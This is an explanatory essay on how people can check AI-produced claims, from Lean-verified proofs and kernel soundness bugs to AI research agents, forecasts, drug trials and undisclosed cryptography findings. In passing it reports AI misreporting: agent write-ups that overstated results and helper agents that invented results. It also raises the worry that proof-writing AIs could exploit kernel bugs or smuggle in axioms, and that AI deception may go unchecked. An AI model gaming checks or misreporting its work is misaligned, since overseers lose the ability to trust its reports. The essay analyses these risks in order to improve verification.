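In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends asking four questions about AI-written Lean code: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but someone has to read the formal statement to answer the first.

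Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still compiles the false statement because it is well formed.

A mistake that makes the Lean statement false would prevent anyone from finishing the proof, since a false statement has no correct proof. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents that are multiples of 4. It would be true and far easier to prove, because Fermat himself proved the case *n* = 4 in the seventeenth century and the other multiples follow from it. The kernel would accept the proof, although the file, named "FermatsLastTheorem",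 would prove only this special case.

A Lean expert can usually spot such a problem quickly if Mathlib already defines every term in the statement. The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder case. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no larger family. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library.

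The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates reading speeds that work out to ten lines of code a minute. At that pace, just reading the definitions would take over nine hours, and checking them would take much longer. When Buzzard wrote the Xena Project post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

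Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left one of the real groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But this argument is weaker for definitions that are too broad, because a list with an entry loose enough to include every group would be very easy to prove complete.

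### What came with OpenAI's papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models. About 290 came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project post, though the post also puts the share at around 45%, which would be about 325 papers. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

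OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers. In about one in eight of the papers with code, Lean had not checked the main result. Three papers without Lean code have already been withdrawn over a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel would normally catch.

An outsider can run the checks on a release like this. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". This doesn't test whether the proofs establish what the papers claim.

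Other publishers of Lean code have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on its own website, which is written by AI models. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. AI agents also compared the pages with the files, so they may have missed other such statements.

Careful teams have people audit the formal statement. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem from an existing paper. One of the existing paper's authors and the project team then read the final statement and every definition it depends on, looking for added assumptions or weakened conclusions.

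Even when the formal and written statements of a theorem match, the written proof may be wrong. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but someone who wants to learn from the written argument, or reuse a step from it, can't rely on the Lean check.

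### Running the code and comparing the statements

Compiling Lean code means having Lean process all of it and check that nothing fails. An ordinary computer can do this for a short proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled.

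Code that compiles may not prove the theorem the reader has in mind. An author could redefine a term somewhere in thousands of files so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025) raised this worry on the Lean community's chat forum, noting that AI systems might have learned subtle hacks during training. He wanted a tool that would leave people with only a short statement and its definitions to check by hand.

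Comparator is a tool of this kind. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the user supplies a "challenge" file that contains the theorem with its proof left blank. The other party supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then checks that:

- the theorem and all the definitions it uses are the same in both files
- the proof uses only axioms that the user has permitted, normally Lean's three standard ones
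- Lean's kernel accepts the proof
- a second kernel called nanoda also accepts it, if the user chooses this option.

The guarantee holds only if the user can trust everything the challenge file relies on and has not compiled the solution beforehand, because malicious code in it could have altered the challenge.

Comparator also can't make up for a badly designed challenge. Suppose a solver must fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. The solver can instead fill in the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and correctly prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore tells users to have someone check any answer that fills in a definition.

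### The bug that "disproved" the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof in Lean, which both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had happened. When one kind of definition was nested inside another, the kernel failed to check some of the inner definition's parts. A proof could use this gap to derive a contradiction, and in logic any statement at all follows from a contradiction. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example of the bug and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

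Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in Nanoda let the disproof through. Its developers had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared keeping a separately checkable proof to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialising in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This answers Paulson's doubt about second checkers well, although the bugs were found by deliberate search rather than in false proofs that anyone had put forward.

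In October, Lean began to include kernels that come with proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude also proved that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still make it go wrong, so Breitner had AI translate it into another programming language, Rust. The same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

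AI systems that write proofs could in principle look for bugs in the proof checker's kernel instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen one try this unless someone told it to.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where its value is 0) are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

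On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page announcement and 17.4 million lines of Lean code, a figure reported that day by Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge did not publish a written proof, saying that the draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. The draft is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

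Nobody could have read either the draft or the code in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the proof. They answered Buzzard's questions in turn:

- **The statement.** Alpöge had proved Mathlib's existing version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
- **Compiling.** Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
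- **The theorem proved.** Comparator and a similar tool confirmed that it was the same as Mathlib's.
- **Kernel bugs.** The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron (the Rust translation) and several other checkers all accepted the proof.

Claude had worked on the proof and on con-leche, and Sutherland (2026) also used it to run his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Depending on Claude for everything would be worrying, but other people ran the checks too, and nanoda is a separate program by a different author.

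A person has to read only about twenty lines to know what Alpöge proved, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them. They cover the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis amounts to this: if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

The exception for 1 shows why even a single line needs expert readers. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.977 there. The first draft of the formal statement did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero with a real part of 1, and the formal version of the hypothesis would have been false for a reason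 unrelated to prime numbers.

### What different people can confirm

Sutherland published the exported proof, so nobody has to compile the 17 million lines again. The table shows what three kinds of people could confirm for themselves. Its times for reading the statement and definitions are rough guesses.

| Who is checking | What they can confirm | Time and equipment | What they still take on trust |
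|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson who can follow technical instructions | A checker accepts the proof, and the theorem matches the one in the challenge file | Under 4 minutes on 64 processor threads with about 50 GB of memory, plus a 7.7 GB download and setting up | That the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checker is sound |
| Mathematician from another field | The formal statement matches the textbook one, line by line | An hour or less | That Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly |
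| Number theorist who knows Lean | Mathlib's definitions are correct too | Days, perhaps | That the checkers and computers worked properly |

None of these people would learn why the theorem is true. Cutts calculates that reading all the code would take more than 13 years of full-time work.

The layperson needs a machine with much more memory than a normal laptop has, but can rent one by the hour. Interpreting the results can also take some knowledge. When Sutherland ran the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean, both stopped without accepting the proof because they were older versions that did not support one type of definition in it. Neither had found a mistake, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. A layperson who had run only the older versions might reasonably have concluded that the proof had failed.

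After dozens of experts have run the checks, one more run by a layperson adds very little evidence. Most people will believe the experts, as they would with any theorem. But with a machine-checked proof, anyone who suspects a mistake or fraud can test the claim in an afternoon without the cooperation of the people who made it, so a false claim would be unlikely to last long.

A written proof is much harder to verify. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

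Even when a proof is easy to check, people may not check it or listen to those who have. Singal (2026) describes in *The Strange, Dark Tale* how many people amplified a supposed debunking of the proof. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude研究黎曼猜想引争议* (2026) that others misread Alpöge's apology for his untidy code as an admission that the proof was wrong, and that he had to explain that he had not withdrawn it.

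### Proof without understanding

Some mathematicians and philosophers doubt that a successful check is enough. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a version of this objection in 1979. They argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, teaching and using it, and concluded that formal verification could never do for computer programs what proofs do for mathematics. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which cites their paper, calls automated proof-solving "the Same Old Dead End" in its subtitle.

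*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) accepts that mathematicians decide socially which proofs to believe, but argues that the three were wrong about where this process would lead. The Riemann case supports this argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, compared results and ran checkers written by different authors, and experts had debated the formal statement years before anyone had a proof. The process was still social, but people examined the statement and the checkers instead of the proof's argument.

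The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic, but Friedman would not say he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

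Mathematicians can't meet this standard for most of the results they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* points out that researchers can't check everything personally, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Lean is also an authority in this sense, but anyone with a large enough computer can test it. Friedman's objection changes little for laypeople, who could never have followed the proof in any form. They already had to rely on authority, and a machine-checked proof reduces how much they have to take on trust.

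De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be something people can share and understand. They argue in part that a traditional proof gives a reader reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because the reader can in principle check it alone. They acknowledge that written proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and depend on background knowledge that only experts have.

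The Association for Human Mathematics goes further in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), arguing that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The association published the statement before the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported their checks, and no long written proof can offer full certainty either. The complaint about understanding is much stronger, and Buzzard, whose questions the proof passed, shares it. McBurnett quotes him as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

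Much of this dispute is about what mathematics is for. People who only need to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, perhaps because another result depends on it, now have an answer, but finding ideas in the 17 million lines of code that might solve other problems will take a great deal of work. According to Cutts, Ellenberg said a year before the announcement that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof at all, because the point of a proof is to produce understanding.

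However, people can come to understand a proof after a machine has checked it. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) is based on Lean proofs by an AI system called AxiomProver. Mathematicians worked out the ideas in the code and wrote them up as a readable paper. They found this hard because the code spelled out routine details but didn't explain the important steps.

Lean can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had "small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin set out to check it in Lean. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Similar work has begun on the Riemann proof. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. At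 Cutts's reading speed, it would take about 16 working days to read instead of 13 years.

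## Research findings, forecasts and claims that need the world to answer

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the rules of logic. But no program can determine from a written claim alone whether a drug works or where a storm will go, so someone has to run an experiment or wait for the outcome.

### Two papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research questions whose answers nobody could look up. The questions came from two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one of the team's questions with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and access to the open web. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as conference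 reviewers would.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed in character. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The experts scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections.

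The detector agent had tried several signals, found that none worked, and written a paper arguing that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the experts, called this "a huge leap". A few failed attempts can't establish that no signal works, just as they can't establish that no shorter route exists between 20 towns.

Kirgis and colleagues let the agents send drafts to an AI reviewer that received only the finished paper and a review form. Their comparison using this reviewer comes close to testing whether an expert in an adjacent field could have found the faults from the write-up alone, though they did not test that. The last column below is an estimate.

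| Fault the experts saw | What the AI reviewer wrote | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: a sweeping conclusion from a few failures | Six hand-designed statistics don't rule out a better method | Careful reading |
| Personas: traits that looked hand-picked | The traits were "the friendliest possible case" | Experience with experiments |
| Personas: a possibly circular measure | A fixed word list might measure topic, not wordiness | Experience with experiments |
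| Detector: little that earlier papers lacked | The result "largely confirms an existing prior" | Knowledge of the field |
| Personas: writing that hid what the agent had done | A long passage "argues with hypothetical reviewers" | Nothing special |

An expert in a neighboring field could probably have seen most of these faults, because scientists in many fields learn to ask how someone chose the examples and whether the conclusion goes too far. Judging originality is harder for an outsider, who would first have to find the earlier papers.

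Deciding how much each fault matters is also hard. The AI reviewer listed the serious problems among many small ones and mostly returned a "weak reject". Another AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also leaves the accuracy of AI reviews untested. AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers as borderline or good enough for a workshop, but nobody compared those ratings with human decisions.

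Some faults can't be detected from a write-up alone. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the lead agent caught the mistake before the final draft. If it had missed one, even an expert might not have noticed without checking the agent's records.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Expert reviewers also disagree a lot. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. But a second run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults, so the rejections probably weren't just bad luck or a problem with one model.

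### Running the method again

For some research claims, an outsider can replace the reviewer's opinion with a measurement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, and a reader with only the write-ups would have had to guess by how much.

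Repeating a measurement requires more than the finished paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines what the developers of 24 automated research systems released. They released code for 83% of the systems, but released records of the runs or the "seeds" (the numbers that fix a program's random choices so that others can repeat them) for only 38%. Without those, an outsider who gets a different result can't easily tell whether the original was wrong or lucky. Developers can also run a system many times and publish only the best result.

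Physical experiments can go wrong at the measuring stage too. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose developers reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether the team had identified the products correctly.

### Scoring a hurricane forecast

Once a hurricane has passed, laypeople can score the forecast themselves by measuring the distance between the predicted and actual positions of its centre.

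Google DeepMind's model has done very well on this test. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

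The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why such a record helps people who can't inspect the method. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he called statements "esoteric" if a novice can't judge them and "exoteric" if a novice can. A statement can change from one to the other. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse for a certain day and place, a novice can't check the calculation, but anyone there on that day can see whether the eclipse happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right probably has a good method, even if the novice never learns what it is.

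The record has to include every forecast, and each must be published before the event. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one will get all ten right. Someone who heard only about that person would mistake luck for skill.

A hundred forecasts of five storms are much weaker evidence than a hundred forecasts of a hundred storms, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same mistakes. Lowry's comparison covered only part of one season and ended just before the usual peak. Even a long record describes average performance, and the next storm may be unlike any in it.

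### Predictions that rarely come due

Suppose one forecaster gives a certain kind of disaster a 1% chance of happening each year, and another gives it 2%. The difference could justify spending far more on protection. The chance of going 30 years without a disaster is 74% (0.99³⁰) if the first forecaster is right and 55% (0.98³⁰) if the second is, so 30 years without one would favour the first by only 1.36 to 1. Even a hundred years without one would favour the first by less than 3 to 1.

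Both forecasters had said the disaster was unlikely. If it happened in the first year, that would favour the second forecaster by 2 to 1, which is also weak evidence.

A one-off prediction has no track record, so people have to judge it by the record of predictions that seem similar. Deciding which predictions are similar can take as much expertise as judging the prediction itself. For example, a model's excellent five-day forecasts of a storm's position do not show that it can predict the climate in 2100. Someone who is good at forecasting next month's AI benchmark scores may be no better than anyone else at forecasting AI's effects on society in 20 years.

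### What a drug trial checks

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before a request for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

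An earlier trial had encouraging results. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 ml among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 ml among the 17 on the placebo.

With so few patients, those averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo, so the intervals overlap. Small trials can also miss harm. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 20 has a 40% chance of not appearing among 18 people.

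A typical Phase 3 trial reduces both problems by enrolling many more patients and following them for longer. Researchers assign patients to groups at random, so that apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by chance, even in things nobody measured. If neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, their hopes can't easily influence the results. Trials for this disease often follow each patient for a year, because the lungs decline slowly. Recruiting patients, analysing the data and getting a regulator's decision take up much of the remaining time.

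Skipping the trial would mean trusting early signs that have misled experts before. Another drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, also did well in a 12-week trial of only 23 patients. Lung capacity rose by 8 ml among patients taking it and fell by 87 ml among those on a placebo. In two later Phase 3 trials with 1,306 patients, the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity, and the trials ended early (Maher, Ford and colleagues, 2023).

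The medical reasoning behind a treatment can be wrong even when doctors already use it. Doctors used to give many patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, a combination of three drugs that included a steroid. In a 2012 trial called PANTHER, eight patients on the combination died, compared with one on the placebo.

A better AI system might choose drugs that are more likely to succeed, or predict which patients will respond. People could come to trust its predictions as they trust a hurricane model's, but only after many finished trials had confirmed them.

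### Encryption weaknesses without details

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, said that each company had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The public had no way to check this because the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They added that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

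An attacker can prove that a practical attack on encryption works without revealing the method. Someone publishes a public key, the attacker sends back the matching private key, and anyone can test that the two belong together.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack code runs in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

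Anthropic's other July result was an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The attack takes 2⁸⁹ operations, or about 20 billion years on a computer that does a billion a second. Nobody can run it, so experts have to check the analysis on paper. The companies' silence about the weaknesses announced in December could mean either that those are also impractical to exploit, in which case there may be no demonstration to publish, or that they are practical and a demonstration would reveal which algorithm was in danger.

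Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the discovery only weakens the affected algorithms or breaks them completely.

### What a panel could do with published results

Experts could judge a separate set of Anthropic's results, on lattice problems, because they had the mathematics. Some of the new post-quantum standards depend on these problems. Anthropic gave the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November. The group has 21 members, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared two weeks after Anthropic shared the results.

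The main result is an attack for quantum computers whose running time grows roughly as

*n*^(*c* log *n*)

where *n* measures the size of the problem and *c* is a constant. This is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected, which sounds alarming. But the formula alone doesn't give the cost. The relevant standards use *n* = 256. Taking logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ steps if *c* is 1 and 2¹²⁸⁰ if *c* is 20. The first might be within reach of a very large computer, while the second is impossible.

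CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. Older attacks would take much less work, but they are also far beyond anyone's reach. The group noted that the standards become stronger by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so the slower growth in *n* matters less than it might seem. It expects researchers to improve the attack and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

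A layperson could not have made this assessment. A proof checker would not have provided it either, because a proof about the formula can be correct without showing how much computing the attack would take in practice. But other experts could check CIRG's work, and some had reasons to look closely. A day later, Ryan (2026), who works for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography.

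### What Britain's confirmation adds

The best outside confirmation of the undisclosed weaknesses came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He described it as "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice results. He also said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

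Outsiders can infer that the discovery is probably real, because a public agency would suffer for vouching for an empty claim. But they have only those assurances to judge how serious it is, since Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

It is also unclear how much checking his agency did. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred questions to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

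This matters because, as Goldman's article explains, followers who repeat whatever a guru says add no evidence, however many of them there are. Suppose a layperson starts out 75% confident that the claim is true, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the agency checked the mathematics, and would confirm 95% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, its confirmation multiplies the odds by 9.5 and raises the layperson's confidence to 97%. If the agency would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, confidence should stay at 75%. The actual case could be between these two, with British experts checking some of the American work.

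The two companies' separate discoveries might be stronger evidence than the two governments' statements, because if both companies found the same weakness in different ways, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness.

Other experts tried to work out what the companies had found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA, an older system, might be safe for now. Soghoian (2026) collects other views in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed, advised assuming that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much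 into the advisories. A layperson who tallied these opinions would be counting several interpretations of the same few documents, along with hints from people who may know more than they can say.

### Judging the source

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts themselves (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

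Arguments are the least useful of these when an AI system has written them. A novice who can't follow the reasoning might still notice which expert answers objections better, but Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may reflect style more than knowledge. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment filled a long passage with replies to imagined reviewers, but its paper was still poor. Agreement is more useful, provided that the people who agree have checked the claim themselves, as CIRG did with the lattice results.

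Credentials and track records don't fit AI systems well. Companies replace their models every few months, and one model's good record is only indirect evidence about the next. The publishing company's record may last longer. Outsiders could examine Anthropic's July attacks and November lattice papers, and the company did not exaggerate what those attacks could do, which makes its December statement more believable. But a source might be less careful with claims that almost nobody can check.

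The sources of these claims have differing interests. A drug company wants its trial to succeed, which is why randomisation and blinding matter so much. AI companies benefit from seeming powerful, but Anthropic and OpenAI are also paying to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. That is some evidence that they believe what they wrote. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, according to Soghoian, but it is also the public's most useful source of technical information about the weaknesses.

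Goldman's list has less on whether anyone could expose a mistake. Someone would have disproved a false claim about the 668-row matrix within hours, and a bad hurricane forecast proves wrong within days. Soghoian understands that the people who know the undisclosed findings have promised secrecy and would lose access if they spoke. So if the findings were wrong or overstated, the public might not hear about it for a long time. Some evidence may come sooner from NIST, the US standards agency, which plans to publish a new timetable for retiring older encryption. If NIST retires some algorithms much earlier than others, outsiders will have a better idea of where the weaknesses are.

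Most people don't have to settle the question themselves. Whitehouse said that reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get the new encryption without users having to do anything. Organisations that run their own systems have a harder decision. CIRG and the NSA recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, and the danger from future quantum computers was already a reason to do so. But in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the new algorithms are relatively young. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems down.

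## Why some answers are cheap to check and others are not

Anyone with a computer can check a proposed 668-row Hadamard matrix in seconds, while checking a drug takes years. Some AI safety researchers still argue that checking is generally easier than solving. If they are right, people could hand difficult research to AI systems and still catch bad work.

### The general claim

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is often easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, and employers can judge work in far less time than their employees took to do it.

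Leike also points to the two NeurIPS committees, which agreed on 77% of their decisions. A paper there typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and two committees can also agree and both be wrong.

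Leike names some exceptions to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, so poor ones often flood the market. He also warns that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones.

### Wentworth's objection

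John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the claim that "verification is easier than generation" is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, to this claim. Some readers replied that he had misdescribed Christiano's view.

Wentworth objects that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from studying P and NP, where people get used to problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check with a certificate. P ≠ NP would therefore show only that checking can be much easier than solving for problems that are easy to check, not for problems in general.

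For other problems, solving can be easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops), such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Wentworth's remaining premise is a prediction that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way. He has not surveyed household goods to check his prediction about them, partly because each investigation would take so much work.

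### Rejecting whatever you can't confirm

Most people need less from a checker than the halting example requires. Someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program they are unsure about. The programmer can then write one with a counter that starts at 100, drops by one on each pass through a loop and stops the program at 0.

A person who accepts only answers they can confirm will make few mistakes, but will also reject right answers, perhaps most of the ones worth having. Answers beyond every human expert could be among the first they reject. The strategy also protects only people who know that their check is incomplete. Someone who buys a bad refrigerator, for example, may believe they checked everything important.

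A commenter on Wentworth's post argued instead that "easier than solving" does not mean "easy". A buyer who misses a refrigerator's flaws would find it even harder to build a better refrigerator. This seems right, so the refrigerator is not a counterexample to the claim as worded. Wentworth answered that a single property that people can't check can be enough to cause trouble. If an AI system is safe only when it isn't deceiving people, and they can't check for deception, being able to check everything else doesn't help much.

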